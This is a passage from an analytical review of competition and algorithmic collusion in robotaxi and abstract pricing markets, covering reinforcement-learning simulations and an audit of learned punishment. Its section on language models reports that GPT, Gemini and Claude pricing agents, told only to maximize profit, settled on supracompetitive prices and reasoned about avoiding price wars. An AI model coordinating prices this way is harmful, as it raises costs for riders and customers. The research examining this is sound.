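Suppose the historical fare is $10 for a rider on the average wage. If two fleets both charge $10, each has a 25 percent chance of getting this rider. If one cuts its fare to $9, its chance rises to 48 percent, its rival's falls to 17 percent, and the chance that the rider travels some other way falls from 50 to 35 percent. A 10 percent cut nearly doubles a fleet's requests, so each fleet has a strong incentive to undercut the other. If both charge $9, together they attract 73 percent of such riders, the same share a single fleet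 would attract at $9.

Waiting time isn't part of the score, so riders join a queue without considering how long they will wait. Cars and riders in each region meet at a single station, so the long pick-ups that Castillo and Weyl worried about can't happen here.

### Lower fares with two fleets

The main results come from agents that set fares and move cars at the same time. Fares are multiples of the historical fare, and the other figures are for one hour.

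| | San Francisco | Washington | Southern Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fare, one fleet | 0.88 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Average fare, two fleets | 0.64 and 0.67 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.96 and 0.96 |
| Profit, one fleet | $12,286 | $16,816 | $18,504 |
| Combined profit, two fleets | $10,415 | $13,461 | $17,481 |
| Rides, one fleet | 1,274 | 3,860 | 3,528 |
| Rides, two fleets | 1,379 | 4,414 | 3,561 |
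| Average wait, one fleet | 1.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Average wait, two fleets | 1.9 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Unserved requests, one fleet | 24% | 7% | 20% |
| Unserved requests, two fleets | 36% | 22% | 32% |

With a second operator, fares were about 26 percent lower in San Francisco, 12 percent lower in Washington and 6 percent lower in Manhattan. Profits fell by 15, 20 and 6 percent respectively. Toft and colleagues give a smaller profit loss for Washington, 7.1 percent, because they compare the best policy in each case. Two fleets in Washington did best by leaving fares at the historical level and only moving cars. Toft and colleagues point out that operators with identical fixed fares aren't competing on price.

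The Washington results come closest to the textbook account of market power. The single fleet there charged more and carried 13 percent fewer people than the two fleets did with the same number of cars. In Manhattan, the single fleet also charged more but carried almost as many people, so its higher fare mostly turned away riders it had no car for.

Lower fares seem to contribute more to the longer waits than splitting the cars between two operators does, although Toft and colleagues attribute the waits to the inefficiency of the split. In their results, when the operators charged historical fares and only moved cars, two fleets had about the same waits as one in San Francisco and slightly shorter waits in the other cities, and their combined profit was at most about 2 percent lower. When the operators could also set fares, competition lowered fares and brought in more requests than the cars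 could handle.

In San Francisco, about 97 percent of potential riders asked for a robotaxi at the two fleets' fares, and more than a third of those who asked never got one. The average waits in the table probably leave these people out, because if a third of riders gave up after six minutes, that alone would push the average above two minutes.

An operator with more requests than cars can usually raise its fare a little, give just as many rides and earn more. Some riders can go unserved even when fares are set well, because one multiplier has to cover every trip from a region, requests arrive at random, and some riders are still in the queue when the hour ends. But with this many unserved requests, at least some fares were probably too low even for an operator that cared only about its own profit.

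### How fares vary with place, fleet size and income

In Toft and colleagues' simulation of Manhattan with agents that could set fares but not move empty cars, neither operator was consistently cheaper. In the first three minutes, one charged slightly less in four busy regions and the other charged slightly less in the remaining eight. The multipliers differed by up to 83 percent between the busy north and the quiet south. Toft and colleagues interpret the small differences between the operators as strategic undercutting, in which each gains riders where that is profitable and avoids giving away too much elsewhere. That may be right, but two agents that learn separately would rarely arrive at identical fares, so one would usually be slightly cheaper somewhere even without undercutting.

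The number of cars had a much clearer effect. Toft and colleagues varied the total number of cars in Manhattan and split them evenly between the two operators. The last column shows what the operators would have earned by keeping historical fares and never moving an empty car.

| Cars | Average fare | Rides | Combined profit | Profit with historical fares and no rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
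| 450 | 1.04 | 2,564 | $14,171 | $12,271 |
| 650 | 0.96 | 3,561 | $17,481 | $16,048 |
| 850 | 0.88 | 4,539 | $19,513 | $18,684 |
| 1,050 | 0.79 | 5,513 | $20,373 | $20,668 |
| 1,250 | 0.71 | 6,440 | $20,306 | $21,955 |

The agents lowered their fares enough to keep the extra cars in use, and each car gave between 5.2 and 5.7 rides in the hour at every fleet size. The lower fares are consistent with scarcity rent, which falls as cars become plentiful. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also reports that a single platform's learned fares fell as its fleet grew from 60 to 300 taxis.

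With 1,250 cars, the two operators could have earned 8 percent more if both had left fares alone, but each had an incentive to undercut the other. This result is similar to Siddiq and Taylor's argument that platforms with too many cars can lose the savings from automation through competition.

Toft and colleagues also gave the operators unequal shares of Manhattan's 650 cars. When each had half, both charged 0.96 times the historical fare. When one had 65 cars and the other 585, the small operator charged 1.10 times that fare and the large one 0.93 times. Toft and colleagues conclude that unequal fleets compete less directly on price.

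The choice model may account for much of this. At equal fares, a fleet of 65 cars attracts as many requests as a fleet of 585, because the score has no term for waiting time or fleet size. Real riders would probably notice that the small operator rarely had a car nearby. In the simulation, the small operator gets far more requests per car and can fill its cars at a higher fare, while the large one has to discount. The small operator earned about $36 a car and the large one about $24.

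Combined profit was highest when the cars were split 40 to 60 and lowest when they were split 10 to 90. Chen and Geroliminis (2026), in *Strategic Dispatching Equilibrium under Competition in Multi-Regional Ride-Hailing Markets*, found something similar in a model of two companies and two regions without learning agents. Combined profit and the number of rides were higher with balanced fleets than with very unequal ones. The smaller company tended to keep its cars in one region and served both regions only once its share of the cars passed a threshold. This pattern resembles the local monopolies that Sen and Ghosh found and is a reason to look at fares by neighborhood as well as by city.

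Fares also rose with riders' incomes. Toft and colleagues simulated a version of Manhattan in which the average wage varied between regions from $10 to $30 an hour. The agents had no data on riders' incomes, but they learned to charge more in the richer regions and to send empty cars there from the poorer ones. The two operators charged 1.32 and 1.31 times the historical fare on average, up from 0.96. They gave 16 percent fewer rides and earned 35 percent more. These results follow partly from the score, in which a dollar of fare counts for less when the rider earns more. Even so, they show that two competing fleets can charge well above the historical fare simply because some of their customers can afford it.

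### Whether the fares are competitive

In the experiment, two agents learned lower fares than one agent did. But Toft and colleagues did not calculate the Nash fare for any city, so we can't tell from their results whether the duopoly fares were still above the competitive level.

Their choice model makes it easy to see why this matters. Take riders on the average wage, a historical fare of $10, a running cost of $6 and as many cars as anyone needs. The monopoly fare is then $9.21 and the Nash fare with two fleets is $7.82. Suppose two learning agents settled at $8.50. Their fare would be 8 percent below the monopoly fare, which looks like healthy competition. But the collusion index would be

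(8.50 − 7.82) ÷ (9.21 − 7.82) = 0.49,

so the agents would have gone about half of the way from the Nash fare to the monopoly fare. Fares that fall when a second fleet arrives can still be supracompetitive.

Some of the results do suggest that the agents were competing. The large fleets in Manhattan earned less than they would have at historical fares, so they clearly weren't maximizing their joint profit. The many unserved requests also suggest that fares were too low to match riders to cars, which is the opposite of what a cartel would want. Settling the question would require computing the Nash fare for each region with its limited number of cars, which would take much more work than the example above.

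A test that needs less computation would be to freeze one trained agent and retrain the other from scratch. If the new agent earned noticeably more than the one it replaced, the original pair was not in equilibrium. *Learning-based control of AMoD in competitive environments* (2025), a conference abstract on an earlier version of this work, reports that the learned policies converge to an equilibrium. But steady profits at the end of training show only that the policies have stabilized, and an agent might still earn more by charging a different fare.

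In the earlier version, neither agent could see what its rival was doing. Toft and colleagues tested the effect of hiding each operator's fares from the other in Manhattan. Average fares barely changed, staying within 0.01 of their previous level, and combined profit rose slightly. They suggest that a rival's fares may be mostly noise while both agents are still learning. Hiding the fares should have had a larger effect if the agents had kept fares up by watching for price cuts and responding to them, though an agent could still notice a cut from a drop in its own requests.

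The design of the simulation gives such behavior little chance to develop. Each episode lasts one hour, divided into 20 steps, and the next episode starts afresh. An operator that undercuts its rival at 7 p.m. risks at most 57 minutes of retaliation. A real operator would face the same rival the next day, and that rival could keep fares low for weeks. Toft and colleagues' agents adapt to each other during training, but a trained policy can't respond to anything that happened the evening before. In the abstract markets where researchers have found high prices, agents usually interact without such resets.

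The choice of hour matters too. In the previous section's worked example, a monopolist added nothing to the peak fare when every car was busy, and overcharged mainly in quiet hours. Toft and colleagues simulated only the evening peak, and they leave the study of collusion to future work. *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (2026) reports one run of another simulated fleet in which the cars were in use 28 percent of the time in the hour from 4 p.m. and 96 percent in the hour from 7 p.m. Two operators with most of their cars idle in the afternoon would have more to gain from keeping fares up then than at the peak, so a study of coordination should include those hours.

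### A monopolist that earned too little

In one comparison the duopoly earned more than the monopoly, which should not happen. When the Manhattan agents could set fares but not move empty cars, a single fleet earned $17,004 and two fleets earned $18,632 together, almost 10 percent more. The gap was smaller in San Francisco, where a single fleet earned $8,629 and two fleets earned $8,919 together.

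Toft and colleagues suggest that competitive pricing may stimulate demand in a dense area like Manhattan. But a monopolist can also stimulate demand by charging less. In principle, it could charge the same fares as competing fleets would, pool all their cars and earn at least about as much as they would combined.

Riders in the monopoly runs don't seem to have been harder to attract. If they had been, that argument would fail. At historical fares in Manhattan, one fleet received 4,706 requests and two fleets together received 4,683. Because Toft and colleagues set the constant in the score separately for each case, the totals should also match at any other fare that both operators charge, as they did at $9 in the earlier example. A duopoly can charge two different fares in the same region, which a monopolist can't, but the differences were small and seem unlikely to explain a gap of 10 percent.

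The monopoly agent most likely failed to find its best fares. It charged 1.07 times the historical fare on average and gave 2,778 rides, while the competing agents charged 0.95 times that fare and gave 3,338. Even the single Manhattan fleet that could both set fares and move cars earned less than the two fleets that could only set fares. It made just $4 more profit than a fleet that kept the historical fares and only moved cars.

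This weakens the main comparison, at least in Manhattan. If the monopoly agent was charging the wrong fares, the 6 percent difference between one fleet and two could be partly due to a training error. The much larger differences in San Francisco and Washington are more convincing, although their size is also uncertain. Toft and colleagues averaged their results over ten test runs of trained policies. The small spreads they report reflect random differences in riders from one evening to the next, and don't show how much the fares would change if someone repeated the training.

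### Fares inherited from human drivers

*Agent-Based Analysis of Competitive SAV Operations*, by Paithankar, Jayashankar and colleagues, used a fare formula based on what Uber and Lyft charge instead of agents that learn. (An SAV, or shared autonomous vehicle, is a robotaxi.) The paper simulated two competing operators in Bloomington, first with fixed fares and then with variable ones. The variable fares raised total profit by 174 percent, while demand fell by about 14 percent and the combined fleet shrank from 455 cars to 385. Profit per car rose from $107 to $348 a day, and the share of miles driven empty fell from 32 to 25 percent.

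The variable fares were also far higher than the fixed ones, which makes these results hard to interpret. For a standard ride of 4.5 miles and 15 minutes, the fixed fares were $5.30 with one operator and $3.40 with the other, while the formulas for Uber and Lyft both give about $14 before any adjustment for the hour. Average revenue per ride in the published tables rose by less, from about $10 to $12 for one operator's standard service and from $9 to $16 for the other's. An operator that raised its fares but kept them fixed might also have earned much more with fewer cars.

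The operator with the lower fixed fares received nearly four fifths of the total increase in profit. Its average daily profit per car rose from about $11 to $492, while the other operator's rose from $189 to $265. Paithankar and colleagues report that daily profit per car for the second operator's standard cars rose from $59 to $386, but their own revenue and cost figures give a starting profit of $242. The $59 is almost certainly an error, because only $242 is consistent with that operator's average of $189. Starting from $242, profit on those cars rose by about 60 percent.

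The fare formula comes from millions of human-driven trips in New York in September 2024. Paithankar and colleagues estimated how much each mile, each minute and the hour of the day added to the fare. Drivers received $13.70 of the average $16.19 fare. When the simulation applies these fares to a driverless fleet, the operator keeps the drivers' share and pays only for the cars. Much of the extra profit could come from this alone.

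The formula also carries over surcharges meant to attract drivers. Uber's fares in the data rise after 1 a.m. and peak between 4 and 5 a.m., which Paithankar and colleagues explain as a way to fill shifts that few drivers want. They put the peak surcharge at $0.90 a minute, although the figure in their regression table looks more like $0.90 a trip. A robotaxi fleet has no drivers to attract. It has no shortage of cars to ration before dawn either, since each service in the simulation receives between 10 and 50 requests an hour then and the operators have hundreds of cars. The night surcharge therefore only makes rides more expensive, whereas a planner with that many idle cars would charge just the running cost.

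A real company could easily repeat this mistake by moving its existing fare software to a driverless fleet, or by training an agent on old records and never letting it try other fares. The resulting night fares could look like a sign of market power or even coordination when they were left over from an earlier business. Toft and colleagues' agents also start from old taxi fares but can move away from them, and their fares in San Francisco ended up about a third lower.

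The variable-fare formula responds only weakly to shortages. Uber's version includes a small charge for high demand, and Lyft's has none. Neither includes the rival's fare, and Paithankar and colleagues acknowledge that their operators don't respond to each other, so the simulated profits may be too high. With variable fares, the median wait for one operator's standard service reached almost 17 minutes at 8 a.m., compared with about 5 minutes under fixed fares. That operator also had fewer standard cars, but a fare meant to ration them should have prevented such a long wait.

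Paithankar and colleagues warn regulators that simple fare caps could reduce fleets' revenue so much that operators have to withdraw some services. A cap as low as the fixed fares in their study might well do that. To show that flexibility itself keeps a service running, they would have to compare variable fares with fixed fares at the same average level and with the same number of cars.

### Learning platforms that still pay drivers

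In *Algorithmic collusion in a two-sided market*, Koirala and Laine (2024) trained agents for two platforms with human drivers. Each agent set both the fare and the drivers' pay per mile, and neither could see the other's prices. Koirala and Laine kept the learning method and settings the same and changed only how quickly drivers could switch platforms.

When drivers could switch platforms immediately, the agents raised pay until it almost equaled the fare, and profits shrank. With slower switching, pay fell toward $5 a mile, just enough to cover drivers' gas, and both platforms made large profits. Koirala and Laine call this collusion on the supply side.

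The low driver pay may not be a sign of collusion. If few drivers leave when their pay falls, low pay is attractive even to a platform that ignores its rival. As with the robotaxi fares, a test for collusion would need to calculate what two competing platforms would pay drivers who switch slowly, then check whether the agents paid less. The simulation also has only two locations, so it is much simpler than a real city.

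The agents made their money by holding down drivers' pay, but a robotaxi company has no drivers to underpay. If two robotaxi companies coordinate, they have to do it through their fares, the size of their fleets or the areas they serve, and this harms riders.

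## How learning agents come to price above the competitive level

Toft and colleagues' robotaxi agents had little chance to learn to coordinate, because each simulated evening started afresh. Economists who study coordination use simpler markets, with no cars or riders, in which the same sellers face each other for hundreds of thousands of periods. Learning agents in these markets often settle on prices well above the Nash price, though researchers disagree about why.

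### Two agents and fifteen prices

Most of this research builds on the Q-learning experiment by Calvano and colleagues. Its two firms choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. Customers buy one of the two products or neither, following the same kind of logit formula that Toft and colleagues used for riders.

In this market, each firm earns about 0.34 per period if both charge the monopoly price and 0.22 if both charge the Nash price. But if one firm alone cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.66, it earns 0.41 and leaves its rival with 0.20. Each firm therefore has an incentive to undercut, and if both do so repeatedly, they end up at the Nash price.

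The agents start with none of this information and fill in their tables of estimates by trial and error, one cell per period. Calvano and colleagues treated a run as finished when neither agent's highest-rated price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

The average profit index of 0.85 was fairly robust to changes in the experiment. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when Calvano and colleagues varied the learning rate and the amount of experimentation. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

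Calvano and colleagues then took control of one agent for a single period and made it undercut. When both agents had settled at 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period. The agent that had undercut, now following its own policy again, also charged a low price. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The undercut raised the agent's profit at first but reduced its discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

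This looks like punishment, and Calvano and colleagues concluded that it was. They also found that agents earned only a little more than competitive profits if they couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't react to an undercut, or if they put little weight on the future. And after a small price cut, both agents went on to charge even less than the cut price, which Calvano and colleagues argue would not happen if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point.

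In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018), the two firms took turns setting prices, and all customers bought from the cheaper one. When the agents could choose from seven prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended above the competitive level with neither agent able to do better against the other's policy. In 241 of those, the agents reached the price that maximizes joint profit. When one agent was then forced to undercut the other, a price war followed that cost its firm more than the undercut had gained. With 25 prices to choose from, the agents almost never settled into such an equilibrium. Prices usually fell in small steps until one agent raised its price sharply, but average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark.

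The critical review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) suggests that this kind of learned retaliation may have more to do with immediate profit than with protecting a high price. In a market like Klein's, a firm sells nothing while its rival is cheaper, so it has good reason to cut its price even if it doesn't care about the future.

### What else could keep prices high

Researchers disagree partly about what "collusion" means. Some use the word for any prices above the competitive level that learning agents set. Others, including Calvano and colleagues, reserve it for prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing undercutting. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against confusing the two senses, although it uses the broad one. A later paper by Calvano's group separates genuine collusion, in which retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable,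 from spurious collusion, in which the agents have not learned that undercutting would be profitable.

Q-learning could easily fail in this way, because an agent learns only about the price it charges. If it tried a price of 1.66 mostly in early training, when its rival was pricing at random, its estimate for 1.66 can stay too low long after the rival has settled at a high price. The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested this by letting short-sighted agents also learn what they would have earned at every other price. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, prices then fell to the competitive level. Abada and Lambin also attribute high prices to a lack of exploration, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* describes work in which enough random exploration removed the high prices altogether. That last result doesn't rule out punishment, because agents that keep changing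 their prices at random will also find it hard to learn when to retaliate.

Banchio and Mantegazza instead attribute high fares to correlated errors, which arise because the agents learn together. Suppose two fleets each choose between a high and a low fare. Each earns $10,000 a day if both charge the high fare and $6,000 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low fare, it earns $13,000 and the other earns $3,000. When one agent switches to the low fare, its rival's earnings fall to $3,000, so the rival soon switches too. Both agents then record poor results for the low fare and eventually return to the high one. Each agent's estimate of what the low fare earns comes mostly from days when both were charging it, so the estimate is close to $6,000 rather than the $13,000 the fare would have earned against a rival that kept its fare high.

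Agents like these can keep prices high without remembering past prices, so they can't punish rivals. But Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) point out in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that the effect requires slow learning and can disappear at other learning rates.

### Pricing as if there were no rival

Baek and colleagues study a simpler kind of software, which they think is closer to what many firms use. It fits a demand curve to the firm's own past prices and sales, charges the price that looks most profitable, and repeats. It leaves out rivals' prices, and this omission alone can raise prices to the monopoly level.

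Suppose a fleet's rides per hour are

192 − 10 × own fare + 4 × rival's fare,

and ignore running costs. The Nash fare for two such fleets is $12 and the monopoly fare is $16. If a fleet's fares have varied independently of its rival's, its records correctly show that each extra dollar loses 10 rides. Two fleets with such records would end up charging $12.

If the two fares have always risen and fallen together, the fleet's records are misleading. Whenever the fleet charged a dollar more, its rival did too, which sent four riders back to the fleet. The fleet's software therefore estimates that each extra dollar loses only six rides, and it fits the demand curve 192 − 6 × fare. The best fare on that curve is $16, which is the monopoly fare. Both fleets end up charging it because their software underestimates how sensitive riders are to price.

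Baek and colleagues show that fares can start moving together by accident. In their model, firms set independent random prices at first, then let the software take over. If both started below the Nash price, they then raise their prices at the same time. This shared rise goes into both firms' records, and the correlation then sustains itself. If both firms start from the same average price and vary it very little, that price determines where they end up. In the example, two fleets that start near $10 end at $16, while two that start near $14 stay there. Two robotaxi companies that copied their first fares from Uber would start from similar prices, but in this model similar starting prices don't always lead to higher fares.

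Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, find that sellers who ignore their rivals still reach the competitive price if they keep experimenting at a steady rate. If the experiments taper off, prices can settle almost anywhere, including near the monopoly level. But a seller in their model earns more by taking rivals' prices into account. The only stable outcome is for every seller to do so, and prices are then competitive. High prices caused by ignoring rivals may therefore last only until one company improves its software.

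### An audit of the punishment explanation

In October 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso published the most thorough test yet of the claim that Q-learning agents punish each other. They rebuilt Calvano and colleagues' market, trained 1,024 pairs of agents for two million periods each, and then switched learning off. The collusion index, measured on prices, averaged 0.67. When they forced one agent to undercut for one period, the rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier level in 1,006. So far, these results matched those of the original experiment.

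They also forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its own price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, although a firm trying to keep prices up would presumably welcome the increase. Prices then recovered as they had after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same thing. In theory, a punishment rule may react to any departure from the usual price, so the cuts could still be punishment, but Epivent and Lambin note that no documented human cartel has responded to a price increase this way.

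The recovery is easier to explain. When learning is off, the two prices in one period determine the two prices in the next. For 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, all 225 possible pairs of prices eventually led to the same long-run prices, so prices would have returned to those levels whatever the disruption. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92 percent of their runs, but took it to mean that the agents had learned to restart cooperation after any disruption.

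Some of this would happen even without training. Pairs of agents with random numbers in their tables returned to their starting prices 70 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for trained pairs, and took 14 periods on average instead of five. This result also weakens the argument from small price cuts. Depending on the table, prices can move anywhere on the way back, so it's not surprising that they sometimes fall further first.

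The depth of the initial drop is harder to attribute to random choice. The 15 prices average 1.70, so agents choosing at random would on average charge only slightly less than 1.78. The trained agents dropped to around 1.5, close to the Nash price. These low prices may be left over from early training, when the rival priced mostly at random and a fairly low price was the best response. The agents would then appear to punish undercutting even though they had learned the low prices for another reason.

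Two further tests count against the idea that the agents keep prices high by punishing undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched the agents with a scripted opponent that charged a high price until the agent undercut it, then charged the Nash price forever. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents had undercut it, and they never got the high price back. Policies that the researchers wrote by hand in the same table format did punish undercutting, so the agents' tables were large enough to hold a real punishment rule, but training hadn't produced one.

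### New partners and better price cuts

The high prices evidently depended on each agent's policy fitting its partner's, not on a general strategy that an agent could use with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from separate training runs, with learning still off, and the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It fell just as far when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

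Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that undercutting for one period was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. On average, the agent gained 0.035 at once and lost 0.208 afterward. But a firm that undercuts doesn't have to return to its old policy after one period, so they also calculated the agent's best possible sequence of prices, given how its partner would react if the partner's policy were held fixed. That sequence would have raised the agent's profits by 17.5 percent on average, but no agent ever tried it.

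This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that their agents lost only 0.2 percent on average by not responding perfectly to each other and that even a very clever opponent could gain little. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original calculation allowed for only one better choice at a time, starting from prices the agents actually reached. If an agent can make a better choice every period, the small gains add up. With a discount factor of 0.95, gaining less than 0.9 percent of long-run profit each period adds up to 17.5 percent. Across all 225 situations, including those the agents rarely reached, Calvano and colleagues found an average loss of 1.8 percent. Both results could be right, but the larger one is the better estimate of what a capable competitor could gain.

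The audit's training schedule differed from the original, partly because it restarted the market every 10,000 periods, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original rules. The main results held, but the best sequence of price cuts now gained 10.4 percent. That number could change with more pairs.

High prices are well established in this market, but their level depends on how many prices the agents can choose from. In the audit, the profit index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200. Calvano and colleagues found a smaller decline, with an index still at 0.70 with 100 prices, so the training method probably matters too. A robotaxi company can vary its fares by a cent, which would give an agent far more than 200 choices.

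### If the agents keep learning

Defenders of the punishment explanation can reply that real companies might not switch learning off. Calvano and colleagues also gave their agents new partners but let them keep learning. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then quickly rose again. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs needed, at a somewhat lower level of profit. When the researchers turned random experimentation back on, profits reached their original level.

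Relearning took tens of thousands of periods. If fares change every three minutes, 40,000 periods take 83 days. If a robotaxi company replaced its pricing software, riders might get a few months of lower fares before the new agents coordinated again. It's not clear how much the agents' earlier experience helped. They may have settled faster mainly because the researchers had turned experimentation off.

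Defenders also make the good point that learning agents try one different price at a time rather than calculating the best sequence of price cuts. The audit confirms that a single undercut usually loses money, so an agent can learn from its rival's response not to undercut, whatever the origin of that response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation may help stabilize prices in this limited sense.

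Agents can also learn real punishment in some settings. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a Q-learning agent learned a rule that rewards cooperation and punishes undercutting for one period, so competitors do better by cooperating. The audit shows that the best-known evidence for learned punishment, a price drop followed by a recovery, can appear without it, but not that learned punishment is impossible.

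### Deep learning agents

Tables are impractical for a robotaxi fleet, which faces far more than 225 situations. Agents that use neural networks, like those of Toft and colleagues, can apply what they learn from one price to similar prices. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, put two such agents in Calvano and colleagues' market and let them charge any price in the permitted range. Both agents used a form of the actor-critic method described in the first section.

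Prices rose within about 50,000 periods, compared with hundreds of thousands or more for Q-learning. With a fare change every three minutes, 50,000 periods is still about 104 days. The profit index ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 and averaged about 0.3, which is lower than the roughly 0.4 that random prices within the permitted range would have given.

Frick also tested single-period undercutting and found that it was unprofitable in 36 percent of cases and would have gained the agent almost nothing in many others. But the unprofitable share was even higher, at 41 percent, after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level. Nobody gains by undercutting at the Nash price, so an unprofitable undercut indicates punishment only if prices were already high. Frick did find runs that combined high prices with retaliation, so faster agents can learn this behavior, though not reliably.

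Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared Q-learning with two deep learning methods, PPO and DQN, in several markets, including one in which firms had limited capacity. Their results were more reassuring, as the deep learning agents generally ended up closer to the Nash price, especially when one firm used PPO and the other DQN. They also quickly outperformed already-trained Q-learning agents, which fits the audit's finding that a capable rival can exploit such agents.

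The two studies got different results for PPO. Frick reports in a footnote that PPO agents reached a profit index above 0.8 in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever the rival did. Deng and colleagues found that PPO agents priced fairly competitively. Both studies used the logit market, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers set up and trained the agents. It would therefore be hard to predict a company's fares just from knowing that it uses PPO.

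### Language models as pricing agents

A company could also ask a language model to set its prices. Language models need no training in the particular market and can coordinate much faster than Q-learning agents. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in the same logit market. They instructed each copy to maximize long-run profit, without suggesting coordination, providing the demand formula or revealing that its competitor was also software. Prices ended up above the Nash level within 300 periods, or 15 hours if fares change every three minutes.

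The wording of the instructions mattered, as it did when Garra repeated this experiment. When the instructions stressed profit, the two firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist would. Those instructions also led the agents to write more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's latest reasoning with a warning about price wars from another run. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

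In these experiments the firms usually ran the same model, but competing companies might buy from different suppliers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested combinations of inexpensive models from four companies in a market with four firms. The models used little or no reasoning. The Nash price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods.

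| Models used by the four firms | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT firms had a negative index because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers and earned less than they would have at the Nash price. Mixing models had no consistent effect. Gemini and Claude together came closer to monopoly profits than either did alone, while profits in the market with one of each model were roughly competitive. With only 20 runs per combination, these differences could be partly due to chance.

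In markets with two kinds of model, Gemini tended to raise prices but did not benefit most. DeepSeek charged slightly less than its partners and earned more than any of them. After the first 30 periods, Gemini lowered its price in response to a new undercut only 22 percent of the time, and Claude only 18 percent, so their high prices didn't depend on consistent retaliation. An agent that avoids undercutting because it expects a price war may never find out that its rival would have done nothing. Fish and colleagues, however, found that their agents responded to low prices with low prices, so models also seem to differ in how they react to undercutting.

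### High prices without a shared goal

The first section described an agent's revealed objective as the weight k that its prices seem to put on a rival's profit, from 0 for ordinary competition to 1 for full coordination. In all of these experiments, the operator or researcher told each agent to pursue its own profit, so the weight in the reward was 0, but the fares would often suggest a weight above 0.

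The error is easy to calculate for fleets that ignore their rivals. In the example with fares of $12 and $16, k equals the amount the rival's fare has moved for each dollar change in the fleet's own. If it has moved by 50 cents, both fleets charge about $13.71, and an observer would infer that k is 0.5. If it has moved by a full dollar, they charge $16 and k appears to be 1. A fleet can therefore seem to give its rival's profit as much weight as its own even though its software has no information about the rival.

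For Q-learning agents, k depends on the partner. In the audit, an index of 0.67 corresponds to a k of about 0.63 if both firms charge the same steady price. After Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired the agents with partners they had not trained with, the index was 0.13, which corresponds to a k of about 0.15. The agents' tables had not changed, so k can't be a fixed goal of either agent. It isn't a goal of agents with correlated errors either, since they charge high fares only because they underestimate what a low fare would earn.

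The meaning of k depends on whether rivals really punish price cuts. An agent that expects retaliation may keep its fare high because undercutting would reduce its own profit. That agent is doing the best it can, whereas an agent that has overlooked a profitable price cut is making a mistake that helps its rival. The two have the same k if they charge the same fare.

Some prices don't fit any value of k between 0 and 1. In 4 of Lee's 20 runs with four Gemini firms, the price stayed at 3.00, where all four firms had started. Each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned at the Nash price. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, even though all four would have earned more by charging less.

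## Which features of robotaxi markets help or hinder coordination

Two fleets are more likely to keep fares high if undercutting brings a small gain that later losses soon exceed. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a firm earning the monopoly profit of 0.34 per period can gain 0.07 once by undercutting its rival. If a lasting price war follows, it loses 0.12 in every later period, so undercutting pays only if the firm values next period's profit at less than 37 percent of this period's. The size of the gain and the speed of the rival's response affect what pricing agents learn, even though the agents don't make this calculation. Some agents keep prices high only because they never find the profitable cut.

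### How many companies set fares, and what they can see

More rivals should make coordination harder, because a firm with a quarter of the customers can quadruple its business by undercutting, while a firm with half of them can at most double it. Lee notes that economists have predicted this since the 1960s and that laboratory experiments support it, but most studies of pricing agents include only two firms.

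Coordination on robotaxi fares depends more on how many companies set fares than on how many own cars. If Uber sets the fares for several fleets on its app, those fleets don't compete on price there. The number of companies setting fares could grow in Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo now relies on Uber's app. The investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives cites a Financial Times report that Waymo plans to launch its own app in both cities in January 2028.

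A fleet also has to notice an undercut before it can respond. Anyone can request a quote in an app, so a company could sample its rival's fares across a city, although it might miss member discounts. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, Q-learning agents that saw both firms' past prices kept prices above the Nash level, while agents that saw only their own last one or two prices ended up close to it. Hiding the rival's prices made little difference for PPO and DQN agents, and it barely changed fares in Toft and colleagues' fleet simulation. Visible fares may therefore matter less for the kind of agent a robotaxi company would probably use.

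### Quick responses and busy hours

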